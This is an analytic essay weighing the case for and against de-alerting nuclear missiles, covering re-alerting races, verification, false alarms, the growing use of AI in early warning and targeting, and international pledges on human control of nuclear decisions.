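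Christopher Ford, a former US arms control official, distinguishes the risk that a leader deliberately starts a nuclear war, because striking first looks less bad than waiting, from the risk that a war starts by accident or false alarm. Japan's leaders made a similar deliberate choice in 1941, when they attacked the much stronger United States because they expected economic strangulation if they waited. De-alerting reduces the risk of war by false alarm, but its critics think it would increase the risk of deliberate war by more than that.

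### Silo missiles that cannot leave in time

*De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (Bailey and Barish, 1998) is one of the most detailed critiques of de-alerting. It was written at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Its central claim is that de-alerting makes a first strike more attractive. An attacker today has to assume that many silos will be empty when its warheads arrive. If the missiles needed hours of preparation, the attacker would know they were still there. Weapons that survived the first strike but were not ready to fire could then be destroyed in a second. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) makes the same argument, that adversaries cannot be sure of destroying missiles the United States can launch promptly.

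Even so, the attack would be a poor trade for Russia. Heritage counts 450 silos for missiles that carry one warhead each. Aiming two warheads at every silo would take 900, slightly more than the 892 that Kristensen and colleagues count on all of Russia's land-based missiles. Russia would use up that whole force to destroy at most 450 American warheads, and American submarines could still retaliate. The trade would be better for Russia if the United States put more warheads on each missile, which Heritage notes it could do and which no treaty now forbids.

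Bailey and Barish also value silo missiles because an enemy would otherwise have only a few targets to hit, such as bomber bases, ports and command posts. But a missile de-alerted with its safety switch remains in its silo, and an attacker would still have to use warheads to destroy it.

De-alerting's supporters mostly accept that deterrence needs weapons that can survive an attack. In his chapter of the Hoover Institution volume *Reykjavik Revisited*, Blair rules out any unilateral step that would jeopardise the survival of a country's nuclear forces. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) starts from the same premise as the critics, that stable deterrence depends on making a disarming first strike impossible. But Winnefeld, a retired admiral who was once the second most senior officer in the US military, thinks the rush to respond under attack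 "could easily backfire catastrophically", and he recommends an option to respond later.

Several Cold War hawks also disliked launch on warning. Ford quotes the strategist Herman Kahn, who doubted that it would even deter an attack. An enemy might fool the warning system, or might not believe that a president would fire on evidence that could be mistaken. Kahn thought such schemes tended to be a façade in which "the buttons are not really connected". Richard Perle, then an assistant secretary of defense, told Congress in 1982 that a president would have too few minutes to make a good decision. Both men wanted forces and commanders that could survive long enough for the president not to need launch on warning, but neither wanted to take the missiles off alert.

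Blair's own research weakens the reply about submarines. He argued that the command system was the weakest part of both superpowers' forces. Submarines might survive a massive attack, but the leaders and communications needed to direct them might not survive well enough to carry out the planned retaliation. This gave both countries a strong incentive to launch early, whatever their official policy. Blair concluded that governments should remove the option to launch early. A critic could draw the opposite conclusion, because a country has a weak deterrent if it cannot retaliate after an attack and has given up the means to retaliate before the attack lands.

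Lowering the readiness of submarines would put more strain on communications with them. Bailey and Barish point out that the very low radio frequencies that reach a submerged submarine carry data slowly. If a crew had to receive launch codes by radio after an attack had damaged the transmitters, it might have to bring the submarine closer to the surface, where an enemy could find it more easily. De-alerting steps that leave the codes on board avoid this problem.

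Both camps therefore want sturdier command systems. Ford would keep alert levels as they are and make it credible that leaders could wait out an attack. Global Zero would combine de-alerting with modern, survivable communications, and warns that weak networks raise the risk of a launch on false warning. The two camps disagree about whether better networks have to come before de-alerting. The 2022 review suggests that American officials already think their forces can absorb a strike and respond, which makes it harder to argue that the silo missiles have to stay ready to launch until the networks improve.

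The remaining dispute is about how much retaliation is enough. A few hundred warheads from submarines could destroy any country's major cities. American planners have historically wanted more than that, including the ability to destroy an enemy's remaining weapons, which they call damage limitation. Ford reports Blair's view that the demand to cover so many targets pushed the United States towards launch on warning. Losing 450 silo warheads would seriously hamper a planner who has to hit hundreds of Russian silos and bases, although many of those silos would be empty by the time American missiles arrived.

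### The race to restore the weapons

De-alerting's supporters focus on the time between a warning and the predicted impact. Ford focuses on how long a crisis can last before a leader feels forced to do something that looks like preparation for a first strike. A government with missiles on alert can wait. If its missiles needed a day of work before launch, it might feel it had to start early, and its rival would see the crews at work and start too. Whichever side finished first would have its weapons ready while the other side's were not.

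Critics warn that countries with de-alerted forces could race to re-alert them in a crisis, and their main precedent is the summer of 1914. Germany's war plan required its army to win certain objectives before Russia could finish mobilising, so one country's order to mobilise was close to a decision for war. Ford also notes that Blair himself conceded that countries restoring their forces in a crisis would be prone to "breakneck re-alerting", which would severely undermine stability.

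The race to put weapons back on alert could begin well before any crisis. Each side would have reason to practise doing it faster, to buy equipment for it, and perhaps to hide a few weapons that it never took off alert. Bailey and Barish add that crews in a hurry would cut corners on safety. If budget officials treated these drills as a waste of money in peacetime, crews might be unable to restore the weapons at all.

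Alerts also serve as signals. In October 1973, after Leonid Brezhnev hinted that Soviet forces might intervene alone on Egypt's side in its war with Israel, the United States raised its nuclear alert to warn him off. A force that is already mostly ready can raise its alert level without much visible activity, and American intelligence apparently missed some Soviet alerts. If the weapons started out de-alerted, sending the same signal would mean making them usable again.

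Critics of de-alerting disagree about what an American president would do. The Defense Department expected a rush to re-alert. Bailey and Barish expected the United States to hesitate for fear of provoking the other side, and thought this would invite an attack. Either could happen, but a president who hesitated would not be rushing to re-alert, and the two dangers need different remedies.

The best reply to the danger of a race to put missiles back on alert is to ensure that winning it gains nothing. In the 1997 plan by Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, six American submarines with 576 warheads would be at sea whatever happened to the silos. A Russian government that restored its missiles half a day early could destroy the American silo force but would still have to expect hundreds of warheads in return. The German plan of 1914 offered a chance of winning the war, which re-alerting first would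 not do as long as the submarines stayed hidden. Blair wanted part of the force to act as "ballast", with some weapons already on alert and others inactive but invulnerable, so that neither side had to hurry.

However, a frightened president could still launch a small ready force on a false warning. Building a one-day delay into submarine launches would remove that danger. It would probably not make the submarines easier to destroy, because an enemy who cannot find a submarine today gains little from knowing that it cannot launch until tomorrow.

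The pace of returning missiles to alert also matters. On the faster schedule for the silo switches, a side that started three hours before its rival would have all 450 missiles ready when the rival had 270. If both had agreed to restore no more than ten missiles a day, with inspectors watching, the same head start would give a lead of one or two missiles. Diplomats would then have weeks to stop the process. The limit would have to be physical, such as storing warheads far from the silos, because a frightened government could ignore a promise.

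Ford reports that Russian participants in a 2009 EastWest Institute meeting objected to schemes of this kind, calling it "an almost insoluble task" to ensure that both sides needed equal time to re-alert while also putting controls in place. The two forces differ too much. Making American submarines return to port for their warheads hurts the United States more than Russia, which depends more on land-based missiles. Equal times matter much less, though, if each side has enough survivable warheads to retaliate even when the other re-alerts first.

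Whether the critics are right overall depends on a comparison that nobody has managed to make with real data:

extra risk of war per crisis that would cancel the benefit = yearly risk removed × years between crises

In Barrett and colleagues' model, the median yearly risk of war by false alarm falls by 0.4 percentage points when both countries lower their alert levels half the time. If a crisis severe enough to start a race comes once in 50 years, de-alerting would be worthwhile unless it added more than 20 percentage points to the chance of war in each crisis, which seems a lot. At the bottom of the model's range, the yearly risk falls by only about 0.01 points, and an added risk of half a percentage point per crisis would cancel the benefit. An informed person could believe either figure. The comparison favours measures with a hidden reserve and a slow pace, because they reduce the risk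 per crisis whatever the risk of false alarms is.

### Checking that the other side has complied

Bailey and Barish think inspectors could verify most de-alerting steps only with low confidence, if at all. Inspectors could confirm that a missile had no warhead, but they couldn't rule out a spare warhead elsewhere. A government could install a hidden backup for a safety switch, or use explosives to clear a blocked silo lid. Checking which type of warhead a missile carried might reveal design secrets, which is why inspectors under the old treaties counted covered objects. And in a crisis, when inspections would matter most, the host government would probably treat the inspectors as enemy agents and restrict their access.

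Ford also argues that de-alerting can be destabilizing whether it is easy or hard to verify. If a step is easy to verify, each side will quickly see the other reversing it, and the race to re-alert will start sooner. If it is hard to verify, each side will suspect the other of cheating and have reason to cheat too. In the worst case, both would secretly keep weapons on alert, each believing that it alone had done so. One might then attack and face immediate retaliation that it had thought impossible.

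The first half of the paradox overlooks that monitoring can also reassure. It can show that a rival has not returned its weapons to alert, and would usually show this in a crisis in which neither side wanted war. Without monitoring, leaders would have to guess. If a government did see its rival start returning weapons to alert, it could call the rival about that specific action hours or days before any missile was ready.

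The danger of cheating depends on what the cheater could destroy. A few hidden missiles could be decisive against central depots but would achieve little against six submarines at sea. The United States could therefore safe its silo missiles, the mildest physical step, without inspecting Russia, because its deterrent would not depend on Russian honesty. The objection that de-alerting is hard to verify is much stronger against central storage, which is why Blair insisted on strict accounting there.

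### Safeguards against an accidental launch

Defenders of high alert object to the phrase "hair trigger". A congressional commission led by William Perry and James Schlesinger called it "an erroneous characterization" in 2009, and the Defense Department repeated the commission's judgement in 2018. A launch requires a long series of deliberate acts. Bailey and Barish describe American codes locked in a safe that two people must open together after receiving and decoding an order from the president. Russia requires three people. The weapons also have their own codes.

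Bailey and Barish were also fairly relaxed about Russia. In the late 1990s many Americans feared that unpaid soldiers and failing equipment were eroding Russia's control of its nuclear weapons, and in February 1997 the Russian defence minister, Igor Rodionov, warned that the missiles might soon become uncontrollable. Other officials contradicted him at once, and he withdrew the claim within weeks. General Eugene Habiger, then head of STRATCOM, visited Russian nuclear sites in 1997 and 1998 and called their security "excellent". A Russian general, Vladimir Dvorkin, told an American audience that his country relied mainly on its mobile missiles surviving an attack, not on launch on warning. Habiger's hosts chose what to show him, and Dvorkin had come to reassure people, but Habiger's account is still better evidence than most because he had been inside a storage site.

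The objection is sound for accidents and unauthorised launches, but it largely misses the danger at issue here, which is a launch ordered in response to a false warning. Codes and locks would not prevent that launch, because the president would have the right codes and the crews would be doing their jobs. Bailey and Barish do address false warnings, but mainly by describing the satellites and radars and by citing the alarm of January 1995, which they count as a success because Russia detected a real rocket and stepped up its readiness. Yeltsin did decide correctly, but one leader's decision about one rocket in a calm year is weak evidence that the system is safe.

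Scott Sagan's more fundamental criticism draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in industries such as nuclear power. Perrow argued that serious accidents become almost inevitable when the parts of a system interact in ways its designers did not foresee and its steps follow one another too quickly for anybody to intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts and new ways for parts to fail together. Sagan thought American nuclear command had moved in this direction since the 1960s, as computers and satellites made launch on warning possible. In New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time*, Ford calls Sagan's argument and Blair's work the core of the most compelling case for de-alerting. AI that links more sensors and delivers its conclusions faster would make unforeseen interactions more likely and leave less time to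 intervene.

Bailey and Barish have a better point when they argue that de-alerting would create some accident risks of its own. Warheads in storage or in transit are easier to steal or sabotage than warheads on missiles in silos, and electronics sometimes fail when a crew turns them back on. These risks are an argument against moving thousands of warheads, but only a weak one against the silo switches, which maintenance crews already use.

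An author published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, makes the related argument that cyberattacks threaten nuclear command but do not make de-alerting necessary. Better security would be the direct remedy for an intrusion, but nobody can promise that it will stop every attempt to plant a false warning. A slower launch would limit the damage from one that got through.

### Allies under American protection

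More than thirty countries in Europe, Asia and the Pacific rely on an American promise to defend them, possibly with nuclear weapons. The Defense Department argued in 2018 that this promise allows most of them to do without nuclear weapons of their own. If Washington appeared less ready to act, some might reconsider. The CSIS author calls de-alerting a "de facto No-First Use" policy. The United States has always refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first, partly so that an enemy with a stronger conventional army would risk a nuclear response if it tried to overrun an ally.

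Silo missiles probably contribute little to deterring attacks on allies. Bailey and Barish themselves expected a nuclear strike in a regional war to be carried out by bombers, because a ballistic missile would alarm other nuclear powers that could not tell where it was going. American bombers have been off alert since 1991, and the alliances have survived. A war over an ally would also probably take days to reach the nuclear threshold, which leaves time to load the aircraft.

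De-alerting would also not affect the regional nuclear options the Pentagon is now planning. Colby's staff are working on a less formal strategy review, and the Arms Control Association (2026) reports that he wants "credible, rational nuclear options" for regional crises in which American stakes are limited. Those options would use smaller weapons near the fighting rather than the missiles in Montana that would be safed.

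The objection is stronger against the complete programmes. Global Zero would lower the readiness of submarines, retire the silo missiles and withdraw American nuclear bombs from Europe. An ally that saw all of this at once might well conclude that the United States was becoming less committed to defending it. Deaile and Mauroni suspect that the real purpose is disarmament, and call lower readiness a stepping stone towards it. Ford thinks this association makes officials doubt whether supporters care about deterrence at all. Some supporters do want abolition, but Winnefeld argues for a delayed response as a way to make deterrence safer. Governments could also address allies' concerns by consulting them and changing only the silo missiles, though nobody can predict how a nervous ally would react even to that.

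### If AI finds the hidden forces

Nearly every reply so far assumes that some weapons can be kept hidden. If AI made submarines and mobile missiles easy to find, a government that waited to launch might lose all its nuclear weapons, and the pressure to launch early would extend from missiles in silos to the rest of the force.

The concern that new technology could make retaliatory forces easier to destroy predates today's AI systems. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that accurate missiles had removed much of the protection hardened silos gave, and that better sensors were starting to make forces harder to hide. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation drew on workshops with specialists and looked ahead to 2040. They thought AI might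 help to track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. They also stressed that a country could react to fears about what its rival's AI could do, even if those fears were wrong.

Truck-mounted missiles are the more exposed of the two. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had almost no success finding Iraq's mobile launchers, and Bailey and Barish cited this as proof that such weapons were very hard to locate. By 2018, however, the Defense Department said it was strengthening its ability to locate, track and target the mobile missiles of "regional adversaries". Software can search far more satellite images than human analysts can, and sooner after the satellite passes.

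An attacker would need to strike quickly because a truck keeps moving after it is sighted. Suppose the truck drives at 40 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction, and a warhead destroys any truck within 3 kilometres. The number of warheads needed to cover everywhere the truck could be grows with the square of the time since the last sighting.

| Minutes from last sighting to impact | Distance the truck may have gone | Warheads to cover the area |
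|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 km | 178 |
| 30 | 20 km | 44 |
| 15 | 10 km | 11 |

In a rough example with invented figures, if analysts take half an hour to find a missile truck and the attacker's missile takes another half an hour to arrive, the attacker needs 178 warheads to destroy that truck. Roads would lower the count by narrowing the search, while gaps between the explosions would raise it. AI that found the truck instantly would reduce the count to 44, still far too many for one truck, because software cannot shorten the missile's flight. To need only a few warheads, the attacker would have to fire from much closer, follow the truck continuously, or redirect the warhead in flight. A large country with many trucks is fairly safe on these numbers, but a small country with a dozen trucks and a hostile navy offshore is in serious danger.

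Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks light and most radio waves, so a searcher depends mainly on sound and a few faint traces. AI may help distinguish a quiet submarine from background noise, but it cannot recover a signal that never reached a sensor. No government has publicly shown that it can follow another country's missile submarines across an ocean, though a government that could would have good reason to keep it secret. American spending is some indirect evidence that the United States expects its submarines to stay hidden. Breaking Defense (2026) lists among current American projects a new warhead, the W93, for both the present submarines and their successors. A government that expected to lose its submarines to AI within a decade or two would probably not invest in them so heavily, unless it had no better option.

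The size of the fleet also matters. If an enemy had an independent 50 per cent chance of finding each of five submarines, its chance of finding all five would be about 3 per cent. A further 10 per cent chance that it had discovered a method that works against every submarine of that type would raise the figure to about 13 per cent. A country that depends on a few similar submarines is vulnerable to a single breakthrough, just as a warning system is vulnerable to a shared error. This is a good argument for also keeping some bombers or mobile missiles, and a reason for caution about plans that leave only five submarines.

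Launch on warning would be a poor remedy even if submarines became easy to find. In a conventional war, an enemy could sink them one at a time with torpedoes without triggering a missile warning. As its fear grew, the country that owned them would have days to decide whether to fire the missiles on the remaining submarines before losing them. Being ready to fire within minutes would not protect the submarines, but it would make it easier to launch out of fear.

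American strategy affects how much Russia and China fear AI tracking of their nuclear forces. Better tracking makes damage limitation, which means destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons, preferably before they are launched, more feasible. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), by Daryl Kimball and Xiaodon Liang, argues that the damage limitation requirement encourages Russia and China to launch sooner in a crisis, before American weapons can reach theirs. Colby reportedly wants the strategy review to give it less emphasis. The analyst Ankit Panda expects a smaller change. He told Breaking Defense that the United States would keep the ability to limit damage from either country alone and only put off the problem of fighting both at once. If he is right, Russia and China will each have about as much reason to fear for their hidden forces as before.

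### False reports of re-alerting

De-alerting would create a new risk that governments misjudge whether the other side is returning its weapons to alert. Each would want early notice of this, and would probably use AI to look for signs of it in satellite images, intercepted messages and reports of troop movements.

Suppose software checks 450 silos every day for signs of restoration and wrongly flags a given silo one day in a thousand. It would produce a false report about every two days, usually because of a maintenance truck. Analysts would soon learn to ignore flags on single silos and react only if, say, ten were flagged on the same day. That would almost never happen by chance if the errors were independent, but a large exercise, heavy snow or a flawed software update could cause dozens of false flags at once. These would look exactly like the start of a race to return missiles to alert.

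Governments would have far longer to check a report of re-alerting than a missile warning, because even real re-alerting would take hours or longer. They could task another satellite, ask the other government, or send an inspector to open a hatch. Considering time alone, a false report of re-alerting is much safer than a false missile warning.

A false report of re-alerting is in one respect worse than a false missile warning, which is disproved when nothing explodes. No comparable event disproves a report of re-alerting, and a government that acts on it may make it true. If Washington wrongly believes that Russian crews are re-alerting missiles and sends out its own crews, Russian satellites will detect the American re-alerting. Moscow will respond, and the next American images will show real Russian activity that seems to confirm the first report, with no later evidence to reveal that the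 report was wrong.

This strengthens the case for the protections described above. A government whose submarines would survive an attack can respond to a doubtful report by waiting and asking questions. Cameras or seals that both sides trust would help more than better analysis of satellite images, because a seal on a silo is either broken or intact. It would also help if both sides agreed in advance to wait a set number of days before responding to the other's return to alert with their own. The worst design would combine fast restoration of alert, a vulnerable force and monitoring by satellite alone. The silo switches come close to this if a government has nothing else to fall back on.

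Kristensen and McKinzie argue that high alert sustains itself, since "forces are on alert because there are forces on alert". Lower readiness could sustain itself in the same way, with each side staying off high alert because the other does. A false report could end this mutual restraint, most easily in a crisis.

### Small forces and weak warning systems

The argument that submarines would survive a first strike works for the United States, Britain and France. Russia also has submarines but depends heavily on missiles on trucks and in silos. India and Pakistan can hardly rely on submarines at all. They keep most of their warheads in storage, so they have in effect already de-alerted, and they show that deterrence can work this way for decades. Their safety depends on an enemy not knowing where all their weapons are. AI that could identify storage sites and track the trucks leaving them would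 threaten this arrangement, and the natural response would be to keep more warheads on missiles and disperse them earlier in a crisis.

China may be making a similar choice. Air Force general Andrew Gebara (2026) told a House committee in April that China was shifting towards launch on warning, which he thought would give its leaders new options for nuclear coercion. Kimball and Liang's argument suggests that a country may also want to be able to launch before an attack arrives if its silos and mobile launchers look increasingly vulnerable to American missiles and sensors. China could have both motives, and observers couldn't tell them apart by looking at its silos and satellites.

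If China adopts launch on warning in the next few years, it would be relying on a new warning system, as American and Soviet crews were in the false alarms of 1960 and 1983. A system built with modern software might have fewer faults, but its crews would have had little time to learn what they were, and would have less experience of false alarms than if China waited.

Launch on warning is riskiest and least workable for countries with poor sensors, which might miss a real attack and lack a second source to contradict a false alarm. Waiting for detonations is safer for them if some of their weapons can survive an attack. If none can, they may prefer to disperse their missiles and let local commanders fire them, which gives no one more time to decide and increases the number of people who can order a launch. An outside power that wanted such a country to wait would have to make that country's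 weapons less vulnerable, or at least stop advertising how well it can find them, and few governments have been willing to do that for an enemy.

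## Other safeguards and what governments have accepted

Governments can also make false warnings rarer or easier to recognise without altering their missiles. Most of these measures would be cheaper than de-alerting, and a government could adopt many of them without a rival's agreement. The table compares them with de-alerting.

| Safeguard | Step it protects | What it leaves exposed | Does it work within minutes? |
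|---|---|---|---|
| Human-control rule | The decision to launch | Everything the leader hears beforehand | Yes, but the leader has no more time |
| Fail-safe reviews | Any step | Faults that reviewers miss or that appear later | No, the work comes before an alarm |
| Testing of nuclear-related AI | Detection through to advice | Conditions that testers cannot reproduce | No, the work comes before an alarm |
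| One warning channel without AI | Confirmation of an attack | Real launches whose purpose is unclear | Yes |
| Shared launch data | Identification of a real launch | Unannounced launches and false data | Yes, if the data reach the crew |
| Crisis lines | Judgement of the other side's intent | Lies, and calls that nobody answers | Sometimes |
| AI that argues an alarm is false | Assessment and advice | Errors in data that both programs use | Yes |
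| De-alerting | The time between warning and launch | Bad forecasts, and crises in which crews restore the weapons | It removes the need to decide in minutes |

### Rules, reviews and tests

Under a human-control rule, a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons, so software cannot start a launch by itself. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Daryl Kimball (2026), director of the Arms Control Association, proposes building this rule into the equipment. Governments would keep early-warning software physically disconnected from launch authority and keep AI out of choosing targets. Inspectors could at least look for a forbidden connection, but they could not check how carefully a president weighed a recommendation.

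The rule does little to protect against a false warning that the leader believes. If Brzezinski had telephoned Carter about the 2,200 missiles that did not exist, and Carter had ordered retaliation, a human would have been in control throughout.

The Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025), which brought about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts to Chicago, called for at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear force. That would protect against one leader's panic, but much less against a bad briefing, because both people would probably have heard the same one.

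Governments can use fail-safe reviews to find dangerous faults before they cause an alarm. Isabelle Williams, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), describes these reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. A good review could have prevented the alarm of June 1980, because anyone who read the format of NORAD's test message could have seen that it differed from an attack report only by a row of zeros.

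Reviewers cannot read learned software in the same way. Williams points out that earlier reviews relied on assumptions that may no longer hold, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. A review's findings also go out of date whenever a contractor changes the software. Pugwash's list of possible remedies includes restrictions on silent software updates and designs that make failures visible to the operator.

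Testing can reveal some things that reading the software cannot. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a standard set of tests for AI in American nuclear systems. Testers would measure how often a model invents information under realistic conditions and watch operators use it while tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack it with known methods to see how the software and its operators respond. The memo also recommends adding two Pentagon offices with AI expertise to the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body that approves military requirements for the American arsenal.

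The tests with tired operators are probably the most valuable part, since they would come much closer to a warning crew's situation than the experiments with aliens and students did. But testers can only try attacks they know about.

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest that countries agree on a numerical ceiling for the risk of an accidental nuclear launch, for example one in 10 million a year. They borrow the idea from nuclear power regulation. In 1986 the American regulator set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation, and left designers some freedom in how to meet it.

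Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of the risk from false alarms, 0.9 per cent a year, is 90,000 times the suggested ceiling. Nobody could show by testing that the complete system meets this ceiling, because engineers could run enough simulated alarms on the software but not with a crew. If there were one serious false alarm a year, testers would need about 30 million simulated alarms without a mistaken launch to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below the ceiling.

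Saltini and Pan would instead draw an event tree, which follows a false report through each safeguard that might stop it and multiplies the chances that each one fails. In an invented example with one serious false report a year, three safeguards each fail once in a hundred times:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = one in a million

Testers could check each safeguard with about 300 trials, and multiplying the three failure rates would give a yearly risk only ten times the ceiling. But this assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If a shared error defeated all three once in 10,000 alarms, the yearly risk would be about a thousand times the ceiling, and better software might not remove that error. If the government also waited for confirmed explosions before launching, and that rule failed independently one time in a thousand, the risk would fall roughly to the ceiling.

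A numerical limit would therefore let a government compare de-alerting with technical fixes on the same scale. The figures would be very uncertain, and Saltini and Pan concede that countries may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think trying would still be worthwhile, because it would show that a promise to keep humans in charge is not enough.

### A warning channel without AI

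A government could let AI process most of its warning data but keep one channel, from the sensor to the command post, that uses only older, inspectable software. In 1979 and 1980, direct sensor feeds showed that the alarms were false. Pugwash's participants wanted decision-makers to have access to independent assessments, and this channel would provide one within minutes.

Its value depends on how well the older channel detects real attacks. In the earlier example, a blank reading from a separate sensor lowered the chance that the attack was real from 9 to 0.1 per cent, because that sensor would miss only about one attack in a hundred. If the older channel missed half of all attacks, the chance would still be about 5 per cent.

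An old system might well miss one stealthy missile but would be much less likely to miss hundreds. The channel would therefore be most useful against a false report of a massive attack, which puts the most pressure on a president to fire before the silos are destroyed. It would not show that a real rocket, such as the one launched from Andøya, was harmless, because both channels would correctly detect it.

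The military would have to pay for two sets of software and train crews to read the plain data. It would also have to show the two results separately. If a program merged them into one confidence score before the president's briefing, a contradiction that should stop a launch might appear only as a slightly lower number.

### Shared data and telephone calls

Advance notice of launches can help crews identify real rockets when a separate channel cannot. If Norway's notice in 1995 had reached the radar crews, they would have identified the rocket immediately. A system that sent such notices straight to their screens would work within minutes. A government could use a notice to disguise a small attack as a test, but it could hardly disguise the launch of hundreds of missiles.

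Data that a suspected attacker supplies after an alarm are less convincing. Russia could show American officers its satellite data to prove that it had launched nothing, but it would also have reason to send false data during a real attack. A telephone call from the American president has the same weakness, because Russia would deny attacking whether or not it had.

A caller can still give details that the other side can check. Moscow might say that a rocket is carrying a satellite into orbit, and American crews could compare the rocket's track with that explanation. Calls would help most with a false report of re-alerting, because the two governments would have hours to talk. The laureates and experts in Chicago asked nuclear-armed states to expand their secure communication lines. Pugwash also proposes agreements not to attack nuclear command systems, which would help keep such lines working.

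### Software that argues for a false alarm

Jaganath Sankaran, a public affairs specialist at the University of Texas, proposes using AI to find reasons to disbelieve a warning in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (2019). An algorithm trained on past false alarms would analyze each new alert from several points of view and, if the evidence allowed, generate an argument that no attack was under way.

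One of his examples is the American general Leonard Perroots. In November 1983, while NATO was rehearsing nuclear war in the Able Archer exercise, parts of the Soviet forces moved to an unusual level of alert. Perroots recommended against raising American readiness in response. A presidential advisory board later called this a "fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision", because he had acted on instinct without knowing how tense the situation was. Sankaran wants software to give people like Perroots and Petrov better grounds for their doubts.

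The idea fits the findings of Rastogi and colleagues, whose volunteers seemed to need a reason to doubt the machine more than they needed extra seconds. It would also work within the existing deadline, which makes it easier for a military to accept than de-alerting.

But serious false alarms are rare, and engineers have already fixed the faults behind most of the known ones. An algorithm trained on a handful of old cases might recognise a known cause, such as September sunlight over Montana, but miss a new one, such as a fault in a recent software update. An algorithm that called every alarm false would nearly always be right, but it would be useless to a president. Officers would need to know how often the algorithm would dismiss a real attack, and they have no real attacks to test it on. An enemy planning an attack would also have a strong incentive to trick the algorithm into dismissing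 it.

A more modest version would avoid some of these problems. The software would suggest specific explanations for the crew to check, such as an announced launch, the position of the Sun or a test running on a connected computer. The crew would then act on what it found rather than on the program's output. The software would also need data that had not passed through the warning system it was checking.

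### Does AI give leaders more time?

Marion Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, published by Chatham House, that AI in early warning could reduce the risk of nuclear war by giving leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. AI can recognise patterns faster than people and analyse more data. The Federation's memo also mentions this possible gain in time. Messmer warns, however, that a false report could be devastating, because people may be unable to find out how the software reached its conclusion.

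Blair's schedule for an attack from Russian silos allows a rough estimate of the possible gain. AI could shorten the three minutes in which crews assess the satellite's report, but it would speed up the telephone calls that follow much less. If it eliminated the assessment time, the briefing would end at minute 7 instead of minute 10, and the president would have ten minutes instead of seven.

Those three minutes would all come at the start, since neither the deadline nor the time of the radar confirmation would change. The president would have more time to consider an unconfirmed report, but no extra time after the radar result arrived.

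The faster briefing would help even less against an attack from a nearby submarine. With the fifteen-minute flight assumed earlier, the president would have to give the order by minute 5 to launch every silo missile in time, but the briefing would end two minutes after that.

Sankaran doubts that the gain would be large. He describes the American warning system as already highly automated and thinks AI might improve its speed and quality only incrementally. In practice the gain would probably be less than three minutes, since people would still have to look at the result.

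That check could cancel the entire gain, as Pugwash's July workshop warned in a report that records a range of views, not a consensus. Crews would not have to check every routine event thoroughly, but it would be irresponsible not to thoroughly check an alarm serious enough to reach the president.

AI is more likely to help by ending a false alarm, for instance by matching a radar track to an announced rocket launch, than by speeding up a president's briefing. Messmer also mentions intelligence and surveillance, which might pick up signs of preparation hours before a launch. That would help much more if the signs were reliable, but leaders would be acting on a forecast.

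Armed forces might also use the saved minutes to act sooner. Kimball quotes the head of STRATCOM saying in 2024 that advanced AI would provide "decision advantage", which suggests an interest in deciding better or faster than an opponent rather than in waiting longer. His successor told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were now "integral" to the command's mission. Neither statement shows that a president would have less time. But the promise that AI will give leaders more time depends on governments choosing to use the saved minutes to check warnings, while de-alerting would not depend on that choice.

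### Promises to keep humans in control

Nuclear-armed states have made several promises about human control. They differ in how much of the warning chain they cover.

| Who | When | What humans should control |
|---|---|---|
| France, Britain and the United States | 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| The United States and China | November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
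| US Congress | Defence act for 2025 | The actions that carry out the president's decision |
| Russia | May 2026 | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement |
| The United States | 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions |
| India | October 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

Presidents Biden and Xi made the best-known promise on 16 November 2024 at a meeting in Lima, where they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording would still allow a president to ask AI for advice and follow it, so the promise is weaker than the agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions that Messmer describes. Saltini and Pan add that there is no simple way to verify such commitments.

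Some of the other promises are broader because they include the word "informing", which, read literally, covers the software that processes a warning as well as the order to fire. In 2023 the State Department proposed the same broad wording for a declaration on military AI that it hoped many countries would join, but Kimball notes that the current version no longer contains it. The United States used similar language again in its 2026 report to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

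American law is narrower. The defence act for 2025 includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This principle covers what happens after the president has decided, so any amount of software could process a false track before it reaches the White House without violating the policy.

India made its statement in October 2026 at the UN committee on disarmament. According to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), India also said it was prepared to turn its promise never to use nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal arrangement.

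### Votes at the United Nations

Support from the nuclear-armed states weakened when the General Assembly tried to make human control an international demand. On 1 December 2025 it adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents, listed in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six of the nine nuclear-armed states: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States.

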